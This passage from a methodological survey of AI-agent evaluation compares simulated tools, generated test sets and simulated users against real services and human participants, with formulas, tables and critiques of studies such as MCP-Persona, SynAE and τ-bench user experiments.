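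| Effect of the call | Calls | GPT-5.4: reply match | GPT-5.4: record match | GLM-5: reply match | GLM-5: record match | All seven: record match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 71 | 100 | 77 | 100 | 99–100 |
| 1–2 changes | 50 | 80 | 40 | 94 | 44 | 22–50 |
| 3–6 changes | 200 | 75 | 17.5 | 81.5 | 14 | 8.5–17.5 |
| 7–12 changes | 50 | 74 | 26 | 70 | 28 | 4–28 |

The simulators almost never changed records that should have stayed the same. When a call changed something, they usually got the records wrong, even though they were given the code. No model got more than 4% of calls with exactly five changes right. Some did better on calls with seven or more, because many of those repeat one simple change across a list.

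Models often missed the secondary effects of a call. Suppose a hotel's tool moves a guest from room 204 to room 310. The real tool's code changes the booking, marks room 310 as taken and marks room 204 as free. A language model simulating this tool might reply "Room changed" and update only the booking. Room 310 would still appear free, and the agent could give it to the next guest without any sign of an error. An evaluator who compared the final records would blame the agent for the simulator's mistake.

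Models often gave a perfect reply even when they got the records wrong. Liu and colleagues found that, in calls with at least three changes and wrong records, four of the seven models still gave exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time. This helps explain how simulators can do so well in studies that compare only replies.

The test is harsh in some respects. Some changes include a time taken from the computer's clock, which no model could predict from the code. The models also ran without extended reasoning, and newer ones would probably do better. Some of the finer groups contain only four to six calls. But simulation is often harder in actual use. Many simulators must work without the code, and some must reconstruct the current records from the conversation, so one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

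Training helped only with the simpler calls. Liu and colleagues trained a small model for the task, and it matched the records on 45.3% of all calls, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven larger models. Its match rate was also close to zero on calls with five or more changes.

A tool simulated by a language model may therefore be good enough for lookups, where only the reply matters. It is a poor choice for a test that grades final records, because its errors occur in the calls that such a test examines.

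### Tools rebuilt as code

A program updates every record it is told to update, and does so in the same way each time. This solves the problem of forgotten changes, but the program may still behave differently from the service it copies. MCP-Persona is the most direct attempt to measure that difference. It covers 12 servers for personal and workplace apps, including Slack, Instagram, Reddit and Lark, a workplace app with chat and calendars. Wang and colleagues built the copies in four steps:

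1. They set up test accounts on the real services, and people wrote valid calls for each tool and ran them.
2. A language model altered those calls to make them fail, for example by leaving out a required field, using a number outside the permitted range or combining arguments that contradict each other. The researchers ran these on the real services too.
3. They arranged each app's records as a tree, so that in Lark a user has calendars and a calendar has events. They filled the tree with a mixture of invented details and public posts with the names removed.
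4. A language model read the recorded calls and replies and wrote a Python program that behaved the same way.

To test the copies, Wang and colleagues replayed 50 real interactions with Lark's 14 tools, 25 successful and 25 failed. Before each replay, they reconstructed the records from the time of the original interaction so that the copy wouldn't fail just because a user or calendar was missing. They compared their copy with a simpler one based only on the tools' documentation.

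| Copy of Lark | Of 25 successful calls, also succeeded | Of 25 failed calls, also failed | Overall agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from recorded calls | 23 | 24 | 94% | 93.8 |
| Based on documentation only | 12 | 17 | 58% | 53.3 |

F1 here measures how well the copy's successes match the real ones. The copy built from recorded calls also came much closer to the wording of the real replies. It scored 0.87 on METEOR, a measure of textual similarity from 0 to 1, and the other copy scored 0.32.

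The second row is the best evidence for supporters of real tools. A simulation based only on the documentation agreed with the real service barely more often than chance. It rejected more than half of the valid calls, often because it imposed restrictions that Lark doesn't have. A company that tests its agent on such a simulation could underrate a competent agent.

The first row shows that recorded calls can fix most of this. But with only 50 replays, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%, by a standard calculation. The replays also cover only one of the 12 apps. Because the researchers restored the correct records before each replay, the result is only weak evidence about whether small differences would build up over a long task.

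The copies also leave out some failures on purpose. In the second step, another language model checked whether each failed call had produced a proper error message, and the researchers discarded calls that had failed in unexpected ways. The copy therefore learns how Lark responds to a bad request but not how Lark behaves during an outage. An evaluator can add such failures separately. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to simulate tools using 241,949 recorded requests and replies from real services, and a program in front of the model injects rate limits and network failures. Their experiments measure how well an agent learns in this environment, not how closely the environment resembles the original services.

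Other researchers have built simulated tools from a service's own code or interface without comparing them to the live service in this way. Shi and colleagues collected more than 1,000 real MCP servers and had a language model rewrite their source code as self-contained Python functions and write tests for each one. If a function failed its tests, the model could simplify the internal logic as long as the inputs and outputs kept their format. Because the model wrote both the functions and the tests, a function can pass its tests and still behave differently from the real server.

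Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, generated tools as code from more than 30,000 real interfaces. They inspected some of these tools by hand and found them highly consistent with the official code of τ-bench. But τ-bench's airline and shop are invented, so this comparison can't show that the tools resemble those of a real airline or shop.

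Copies built from recorded calls also require live services, because someone has to create the accounts, make the calls and repeat the process when the service changes. But a few hundred supervised calls with test accounts can replace many thousands of unsupervised calls by agents, and every agent is then tested on the same version of the service.

### Whether agents' scores carry over

An evaluator usually wants to know which agent is best, or whether an agent is good enough to use. The direct test of whether a simulation can answer those questions is to run the same agents on the same tasks with real and simulated tools and compare their scores. No published study appears to have done this. Wang and colleagues compared replies to individual calls. Zhang and colleagues compared a judge's verdicts on attempts by one model, and neither set of tools was a live service.

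Results from training and rehearsal provide some indirect evidence that simulated tools have something in common with the tools they imitate. Castellani and colleagues trained models on simulated tools, and the models improved on several tests, including one with real services. Gecko's rehearsals raised GPT-4o's score on the leaderboard's basic multi-turn tasks from 61% to 72%. But a simulation that helps models improve can still rank two models in the wrong order.

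Similar replies don't guarantee similar agent rankings, because a rare difference can affect one agent much more than another. Suppose a test has 100 tasks with ten calls each. On the live service, one call in each of ten tasks hits a rate limit. The simulated version has no rate limits but is otherwise perfect, so it matches the live service on 990 of 1,000 calls, or 99%. Agent A waits and retries when it hits a limit, while agent B gives up, but the simulation can't reveal this difference.

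| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks without a rate limit | 70% | 75% |
| Success on tasks with a rate limit | 70% | 0% |
| Score on the live service | 70% | 67.5% |
| Score on the simulated service | 70% | 75% |

The simulation ranks B first, although A is better on the real service. Conversely, a simulator whose replies are badly worded might lower every agent's score by about the same amount and still rank the agents correctly. Reply similarity helps find faults in a simulator, but it doesn't show whether the scores can be trusted.

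MCP-Persona already has most of what the missing study needs, including test accounts on the real services and working copies of their tools. The study could give several agents the same tasks on the real Lark and on its copy, with the same starting records, and repeat each task enough times to separate real differences from chance. If the agents ranked in the same order but scored differently, a company could use the copy to choose an agent, but would still need a supervised trial on the real service to learn how often that agent fails.

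## How closely a generated test set matches the real tasks it replaces

A test can be misleading even if it copies a company's tools perfectly, because the invented tasks might differ from the ones customers bring. A hotel that tests its agent mostly on room changes learns little about how it handles refunds. SynAE, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, measures this kind of mismatch by comparing a real and a synthetic collection of trajectories, each containing users' requests, reference tool calls and final answers.

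SynAE measures validity (whether a task's stored calls and answer do what the request asks), fidelity (how closely the set resembles the real one) and diversity (how varied the set is). A set can do well on one and badly on another. For example, 200 copies of one real task may all be valid and realistic, but the set has no variety.

### The formulas

Validity is the share of tasks that pass a check. By default, a language model reads the conversation and the stored calls or answer, then replies yes or no, with no credit for partial success.

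Fidelity combines many comparisons. The simplest one for tool use looks at how often each tool appears. If *p*ᵢ is a tool's share of all calls in the real data and *q*ᵢ is its share in the synthetic data, the total variation distance is:

*d*(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Suppose three tools have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the calls in the real data and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the synthetic data. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the distance is half their sum, or 0.1. Switching one in ten synthetic calls from the first tool to the third would make the synthetic shares match the real ones.

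Tool shares ignore order, so SynAE also compares which tool comes next. For each tool *f*, it takes the probabilities of the next tool in both datasets and computes the distance between them. It then adds up these distances, giving more weight to tools that often come first in a pair:

*D* = Σ *w*_f × *d*(*P*_real(next | *f*), *P*_synthetic(next | *f*))

Here *w*_f is the share of consecutive pairs in the real data that start with *f*. Suppose real agents always look up the booking, check for a manager's approval and then change the room. In half of the synthetic trajectories, the room change comes before the approval check. Both sets use each tool equally often, so the first distance is 0. After the booking lookup, the next tool is always the approval check in the real data but only half the time in the synthetic data, so the distance is 0.5. After the approval check, the next call, if there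 is one, is the room change in both sets, so the distance is 0. Each starting tool has a weight of ½, so *D* = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25. A longer version of this measure uses the previous two calls instead of one.

SynAE turns each request and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Precision is the share of synthetic texts that lie close to some real text, and recall is the share of real texts that have a synthetic one nearby. SynAE also runs several agents on both the real and synthetic sets and compares the agents' success rates and rankings.

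The main measure of diversity is the Vendi score, which can be read as the number of distinct tasks in a set. It starts from a table **K** of the similarity between every pair of the *m* tasks, from 0 to 1. If λ₁ to λ_m are the eigenvalues of **K**/*m*, then:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi Score of a two-task set ranges from 1, if the tasks are identical, to 2, if they are completely different. If their similarity is 0.5, the eigenvalues of the normalized similarity matrix are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is about 1.75. For tool calls, the score uses the same edit similarity that evaluators use to compare an agent's calls with a reference. An evaluator who knows which attributes should vary, such as city and type of attraction, can also compute their joint entropy, which is highest when every combination is equally common.

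### Damaging a test set on purpose

Wang and colleagues tested whether these measures detect known faults by damaging three published benchmarks that they treated as real data. They used 225 conversations from T1, in which an assistant recommends tourist attractions, 200 multi-turn items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and 260 planning questions from ACPBench. They masked a share of the words and had a language model fill the gaps, replaced a share of the tasks with copies of one task, or swapped correct calls and answers for wrong ones.

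The table gives some of the results for T1.

| Version of T1 | Vendi score of requests | Entropy of city and attraction type | Precision of answers | Recall of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 4.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% of words masked | 10.8 | 4.21 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 50% masked | 14.9 | 4.22 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 90% masked | 25.0 | 2.55 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 50% copies | 4.8 | 2.66 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
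| 90% copies | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

Masking lowered fidelity but raised diversity, at least by the Vendi score. Copying lowered both. Replacing correct calls and answers with wrong ones lowered validity almost exactly in proportion to the number replaced.

With 90% of the words masked, the requests differed more from one another, but the entropy column shows that they covered fewer combinations of city and attraction type. An evaluator who looked only at the Vendi score would think the test's coverage had improved.

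On the leaderboard's items, the distance between tool shares was 0.45 with 10% of the words masked and 0.47 with 90% masked, and it didn't rise steadily as masking increased. On T1, the distance was 0.02 with 10% masked. One possible reason is that a small model, Llama3.1-8B, wrote new reference calls for the leaderboard's altered requests, so the distance may largely reflect which tools that model tends to call.

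### Repairing a skewed test set

Wang and colleagues also simulated a developer with an unbalanced collection of tasks. They chose half of T1's attraction types, including sport and culture, and discarded 90% of the tasks that mentioned them. Diversity, an average of several measures scaled from 0 to 1, fell from 0.72 to 0.48.

The developer first tried swapping keywords, so that a request for art attractions became a request for sporting ones. This raised diversity to 0.65 but cut validity to 0.82, because the rest of the conversation stayed the same. For example, the assistant might ask a user who wanted sporting attractions whether they preferred museums or concerts. The developer then generated whole conversations with NeMo, a data tool from Nvidia, using three models.

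| Test set | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Keyword swap | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| NeMo with Llama3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| NeMo with Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| NeMo with GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

GPT-4o-mini nearly restored the original diversity without the loss of validity. This case supports measuring all three properties, since a developer who tracked only diversity might have stopped at the keyword swap.

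The fidelity column must measure similarity to the skewed data, because that data scores 1.00. Restoring the missing sport and culture tasks would therefore count as a departure from it, and even the undamaged original would presumably score below 1. The case study doesn't test whether agents score the same on the repaired set as on the original.

### What the SynAE experiments leave open

A program generated ACPBench's questions from formal descriptions, and the leaderboard's services are invented, so none of the "real" data came from a company's customers. The experiments show that SynAE can usually distinguish a damaged dataset from an intact one, but not how closely today's generators match real use.

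Validity also depends on the model used as judge. Wang and colleagues used Mistral-7B, a small model, and compared its verdicts with human labels on 100 synthetic T1 samples. Cohen's kappa was 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That is enough to detect a fall from 0.99 to 0.82 but not to distinguish 0.98 from 0.99. Mistral-7B is also used to check whether an agent's calls are equivalent to the stored ones, so the comparisons of difficulty and ranking depend on its accuracy too.

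SynAE's ranking comparison is its weakest part because it uses only three agents. It measures agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which for three agents without ties can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Most of the reported values are 0.5 or 1, but two random rankings would reach at least 0.5 half the time. A company choosing between ten similar models couldn't rely on these results.

The difficulty comparison also has an unexplained error. On the leaderboard's items, the version with no masked words matched the original on every other fidelity measure, but the agents' success rates differed by an average of 14.6 points between the two. Differences of that size on the masked versions therefore can't be attributed to the masking.

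SynAE also leaves out interactive environments, because the agent only predicts each next step from a recorded history. Wang and colleagues list them as future work. For a test like ThinkingBox, an evaluator could still use SynAE to compare requests and reference calls, but would need other ways to compare the records, policies and simulated users.

### Whether generated tests are as hard

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) tested whether a language model can replace human test writers. GPT-4-Turbo wrote new versions of two reading tests: CondaQA, which is about negation, and DROP, which requires reasoning about quantities in a passage. In paired comparisons, 16 researchers in the field tended to prefer the generated material because it followed the guidelines more closely.

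All five models found the generated tests easier, scoring 0.4 to 14 points higher than on the human-written questions for CondaQA and 17 to 24 points higher for DROP. Faulty questions don't explain the difference, because Gill and colleagues kept only questions that one of them judged valid and whose answers at least two of three people agreed on. They suggest that the generated questions follow systematic patterns or lack the creativity of human ones. They also warn that their step-by-step prompts may have made the questions easier.

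Replacing the human questions with generated ones changed the ranking of five models on CondaQA but not on DROP. On CondaQA, GPT-4o rose from last to first, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from first to third. The samples were small, at most about 400 questions across both tests, so part of the change could be chance. But an evaluator with only the generated CondaQA questions could not have known that the ranking was unreliable.

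These were reading questions with no tools, and the models are long out of date. Levi and Kadar (2025) tested agents in their paper *IntellAgent*. They generated 1,000 tasks for each of τ-bench's two service desks, using the original policies, tools and database structure, and ran six models on both the generated and the original tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Airline: τ-bench | Airline: generated | Retail: τ-bench | Retail: generated |
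|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46 | 70 | 69 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 70 | 51 | 68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34 | 63 | 43 | 58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 55 | 46 | 62 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28 | 53 | 44 | 56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 21 | 40 | 31 | 48 |

The models' scores on the two versions have a correlation of 0.98 for the airline tasks and 0.92 for the retail tasks, and the order of the models hardly changes. This is much better than Gill and colleagues' result for CondaQA. Despite the high correlation, the scores themselves differ. Average scores were 25 points higher on the generated airline tasks and 13 points higher on the generated retail tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o in retail shrank from 18 points to 3.

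The test was also easy to pass, because the six models differed widely in ability, which makes their order easy to preserve, and both versions shared everything except the tasks and the grading. τ-bench grades by comparing databases, while Levi and Kadar used GPT-4o to write the tasks, play the customer and judge the conversation. Their higher scores could therefore come from the judge as much as from the tasks.

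Some generated tasks may be easy because the request gives away the plan. In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) contrast two requests for a cinema ticket. In one, the user tells the agent to check all the showtimes and then book the first one. In the other, the user just asks for a ticket, and the agent has to work out that it needs the showtimes first. They designed their generator to leave some calls out of the request and to discard requests that list the details in the same order as the calls. They built it for training data, but an evaluator could use the same filter.

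Generated tasks can also be harder than the originals, as Keren and colleagues' new tasks for τ²-Bench were. When Dong and colleagues extended a banking test, the average number of tool calls per task rose from 23–32, depending on the model, to 27–36. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one agent succeeded on 96% of the T1 tasks but on only 64% and 30% of the tasks in two sets that NeMo generated with Nemotron. Faulty stored answers may explain part of that drop. Because generated tasks can be easier or harder than the originals, an evaluator has to run agents on both sets to compare their difficulty.

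Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), whose paper is also called *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, looked at one source of difficulty, requests that conflict with company policy. A language model counted 0.38 to 0.60 violations per task in the 50 airline tasks of τ³-bench, the corrected successor to τ²-bench. It counted 1.5 to 2.3 per task in sets that strong models had written with Levi and Kadar's method. Neither range comes from real customers, so the comparison can't show which set is more realistic.

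The same study shows a risk of having language models rate a test. On a scale from 1 to 10, two model judges gave τ³-bench between 3.5 and 5.3 for consistency, about the same as sets written by very weak models. Koren and colleagues explain that the judges mark down correct but brief answers. τ³-bench often stores only the right outcome, they note, while the generated tasks list every step.

### Comparisons with real requests

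Researchers have more real data on programming than on customer service because developers' conversations with coding agents are easier to collect. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 first requests from real users with the task descriptions in two versions of SWE-bench, a popular test that asks agents to fix or extend software. Of the real requests, 88% stated only the problem, with little or no context, compared with 7% of the benchmark's descriptions.

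They then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests, without changing the code or the checks. The success rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 points. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, though the models ranked second to fifth were less than two points apart on the original tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed first and MiniMax M3 last. So unrealistic wording inflated the scores and changed the order mainly among models that were nearly tied.

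Missing information mattered more than casual language. Kim and colleagues found that changing only the style had small effects that varied by model, while stating the desired behaviour of a bug fix raised success by 8 points. Adding steps to reproduce the bug made no measurable difference.

In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) studied whole conversations from users of JetBrains programming software. They collected 4,782 sessions and focused on the one-third with at least three messages. Bug fixes and new features made up 45% of the users' messages in those sessions but 94% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Users also asked for explanations, plans and reviews, and often switched between kinds of request.

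To measure the mismatch, they compared the lengths of conversations, the kinds of request and the transitions from one kind to the next. Each comparison gives a similarity *S* between 0 and 1, and the overall alignment is:

Alignment = 100 × (*S*_length × *S*_type × *S*_transition)^(1/3)

Because the formula multiplies its three components, a test with the right mix of requests still scores badly if its conversations are far too short. Splitting each of 700 tasks into several messages gave an alignment score of 59.6, and adding questions about the code in well-chosen places raised it to 77.8. Splitting the tasks roughly doubled the cost of running the agents, but neither change consistently affected how many tasks they solved.

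The two coding studies are compatible because Slinko and colleagues kept every requirement and only spread them over several messages, whereas Kim and colleagues removed information. An evaluator with limited time should probably match how much users reveal before matching how they phrase it. Both studies concern code, so results for customer service could differ, especially when the agent can ask for missing information.

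Real tasks also differ from one source to another. Slinko and colleagues applied their method to three public collections of coding conversations and found that all three differed from the JetBrains sessions and from one another. A test set that closely matches how people use one product may therefore be a poor match for another.

A closer match to real tasks is useful only if it makes the scores more informative about real work. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared changes in seven coding benchmark scores with changes in users' ratings when a new model replaced an old one. The correlation was 0.66 for the change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet, but −0.11 from Claude 4 Sonnet to GPT-5. Both figures are very uncertain because there were so few benchmarks, and users may rate qualities that the benchmarks don't measure. Still, the results are a reason not to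 assume that a higher score means more satisfied users.

### When a test should differ from real use

Sometimes an evaluator wants a test set with low fidelity. Suppose 1% of a hotel's room changes need a manager's approval. A faithful test of 200 room changes would contain about two such cases, too few to show whether the agent follows the rule. The hotel might therefore write 100 ordinary changes and 100 that need approval. SynAE would score this set lower for its unrealistic mix, even though the hotel chose that mix to test the approval rule.

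Levi and Kadar's generator gives every policy rule an equal chance of being picked first for a task, however rarely the rule applies in practice, and spreads the tasks evenly over difficulty levels. It then chooses the other rules according to how likely they are to come up in the same conversation as the first. A language model estimates these likelihoods, and Levi and Kadar suggest replacing the estimates with figures from real conversations.

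The average score on a balanced test doesn't predict the average in real use. If the hotel's agent succeeds on 90% of ordinary changes and 40% of those that need approval, it scores 65% on the balanced test. To estimate its success with real guests, the hotel has to weight each category by its share of real requests, which gives 0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 40% = 89.5%. The hotel also needs the separate 40% figure, because an unapproved refund may cost much more than an ordinary mistake.

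The test cases within each category must still resemble real ones. Approval cases, for example, should have the same missing details and kinds of booking as those that real guests bring. Even before launch, the hotel could use requests its human staff have handled to estimate each category's share and check the details.

Evaluators who generate data for privacy reasons have to make sure it doesn't match the real data too closely. A set that copied real guests' messages word for word would look ideal in SynAE's comparison of generated and real requests, but it would expose the personal details the hotel wanted to protect.

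## Whether simulated users behave like people

A test with realistic tasks and tools can still mislead if its simulated users don't behave like real ones. Paying people to hold thousands of conversations would be slow and expensive, so most evaluators use a second model to simulate users. The agent's score then depends partly on how that model behaves.

### What the simulated user knows and may reveal

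In τ-bench, the simulated user receives a private paragraph of instructions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) prints one in which a customer from Philadelphia wants to exchange the desk lamp in an order for the cheapest one available, put any price difference on a gift card, and know the total refund.

The simulated user is supposed to reveal such details gradually and end the conversation once it has what it wants. If the agent asks for an email address, the user should give only that. If the user also mentions the gift card, the agent no longer has to ask where to send the refund, which was part of the test.

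ThinkingBox's rules are stricter. Li and colleagues instruct the simulated user to answer only the current question and to mention preferences only on request. If the agent asks for three details and the user knows two, the user gives those two and asks about the third. The user accepts only proposals that its private facts or the earlier conversation support. If the agent tries to hand its own work to the user, the user replies, "Please handle that; you're the assistant." Only the agent can end the conversation, so the simulated user never quits partway through.

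### How the simulated user's mistakes change the agent's score

A simulated user can lower the agent's score by inventing an order number, omitting half of its request or ending the conversation too early. It can also raise the score by supplying a detail that the agent should have asked for. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ²-bench in Southeast Asian languages, therefore counts serious user errors that helped the agent separately from those that hindered it.

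Barres and colleagues had two people check each conversation in a sample from τ²-bench. They found that the simulated user made errors in 40% of the retail conversations, 47% of the airline ones and 16% of the telecom ones. Errors that prevented the agent from completing the task occurred in 12%, 13% and 6%, respectively. If such errors occur at random, an agent that would complete 80% of the retail tasks with an error-free user would score about 70%.

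Later tests report very different rates of user error. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), people found task-critical user errors in only 4 of 194 conversations. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for user errors that affected the result. With the same agent, it found them in 23.9% of conversations when GLM-5.2 played the user and in 50% when Qwen3.5-397B did. The tests differ in language, tasks and judges, so these figures don't show how reliable simulated users are in general. But the *J-tau* comparison suggests that the error rate depends heavily on which model plays the user.

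### Comparing GPT-4o with human users

In a January 2026 study, Seshadri and colleagues measured how much the choice of user model changes an agent's score. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the user model. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, with standard deviations between 1.2 and 3.5 points, so the 9-point range is probably not chance. Equally good agents may therefore have published scores that differ by that much because they were tested with different simulated users.

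The researchers then replaced the simulated user with people. To choose the tasks, they ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, and sorted the tasks into six groups by how many runs succeeded, from none to all five. They took three tasks from each group, 18 in total. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four of these tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

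To compare the two kinds of user, Seshadri and colleagues adapted a measure called expected calibration error:

*E* = Σ *w*ᵢ × |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

Here *h*ᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on difficulty group *i*, *s*ᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and *w*ᵢ is the group's share of the human conversations. The error is 0 if the two rates agree in every group. An overestimate in one group can't cancel an underestimate in another.

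The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants and 50% of the time with simulated users on the same 18 tasks. The averages are fairly close, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones.

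The result for the hardest tasks is weaker than it looks, because the difficulty groups were based on the same simulated runs. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Some tasks were therefore probably in the 0% group by chance, and the agent would have done better on them in five more runs with the same simulated user, an effect known as regression to the mean.

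By a rough calculation, regression to the mean could account for nearly half of the 30.8-point gap. This assumes that tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, in which case those that failed all five runs would have an average true rate of 1/7, or 14%. Under the same assumption, tasks that succeeded in three of five runs would have an average true rate of 57%, so regression to the mean explains little of their fall from 60% to 39%. The finding that simulation overestimates agents on moderate tasks is therefore more reliable, although it rests on three tasks.

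Seshadri and colleagues also reran the 18 tasks with a simulated user told to be less polite, and 11 tasks moved to a different difficulty group. They take this to suggest that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But even if every task's true success rate had equalled its measured rate, chance alone would have moved seven or eight tasks. An evaluator could avoid this problem by defining the groups with one set of simulated runs and calculating the calibration error from another.

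This problem affects comparisons between groups of participants differently, because everyone drew from the same 18 tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The gap in success remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, but only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group.

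The agent called the right tool with the wrong arguments in 39.0% of tasks for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for speakers of the other dialect. Dialect may not explain all of this difference, because the researchers recruited white speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other. Even so, results from one simulated customer did not reveal a difference of 11 points. Differences between young participants in the four countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

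### The 451-person study

Zhou, Sun and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, in March 2026. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks, with three people per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They ran 31 simulated users on the same tasks.

They summarise how closely each simulated user resembles people in an index from 0 to 100. The index is the average of six scores:

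- **Communication style**, such as message length and politeness
- **Information pattern**, such as how early the user gives details
- **Clarification**, such as how often the user sounds unsure or asks a question
- **Error reaction**, such as frustration, accusations and changes of approach
- **Outcome calibration**, which is 100 minus the calibration error in points
- **Evaluation**, which measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's

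Each of the first four is an average over several features. If a feature has the value *M* for the model and *H* for people, its score is:

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48.

The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The table shows the parts of the index for people and three of the models.

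| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Evaluation | Calibration error (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

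Simulated users were wordier, more polite and more cooperative than people. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29% of people's messages but 1% of GPT-4o's. In a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. In one retail task, a participant returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode, got an authentication error, and needed eight messages. GPT-4o completed the same task in three messages, using full sentences and thanking the agent. When an agent looked up the wrong flight booking, the participant repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do in the meantime.

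Zhou and colleagues argue that this creates an "easy mode" for agents. GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people or users produced lower success rates than people did, but that doesn't mean they were more realistic. They also had low index scores, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates to poor instruction-following.

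The table also shows that a simulated user can produce accurate scores without closely resembling people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest index scores of the 31 models, but its calibration error equals the error between groups of people. Communication style accounts for much of the gap between models and people. It includes how often the user types a dash, which probably doesn't affect the agent's work. For an evaluator who only wants accurate scores, the calibration error is more useful than the index.

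Telling a simulated user to act more like a person also does not reliably make it do so. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back, and show uncertainty and frustration. On the 50 tasks, it became less polite and gave information later, as people do. But it also expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, about twice as often as people, its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

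### How people rated the agent

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed the task and rated qualities such as efficiency. Models that rated the same conversations generally gave higher ratings. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

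People's judgments of success were also only weakly associated (0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1) with τ-bench's own pass-or-fail result, which depends mainly on the final state of the database. Participants considered 70.6% of the failed attempts successful, and 33% of the passed attempts unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency and other qualities were nearly the same for passed and failed attempts.

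The result shows that a pass rate can't stand in for customer satisfaction, and that customer satisfaction is poor evidence that the agent did the work correctly. It doesn't show that the database check is wrong, because a participant who reads that a refund has gone through has little reason to check the amount. But some of τ-bench's stored answers are faulty, so some of the attempts marked as failures may have been correct.

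### What paid role-players can show

The two studies are hard to compare directly, because they used different agents and different tasks.

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks done by people | 18 retail | 165 retail and airline |
| Participants | About 40 in most of nine groups, in four countries | 451 in the United States |
| Simulated users compared with people | GPT-4o | 31 models |
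| Agent's success with people | 45.2% (US) | 63.6% |
| Agent's success with simulated users | 50% | Up to 77.8% |
| Calibration error | 15.1 points (US) | 8.1 to 33.9 points, depending on the model |

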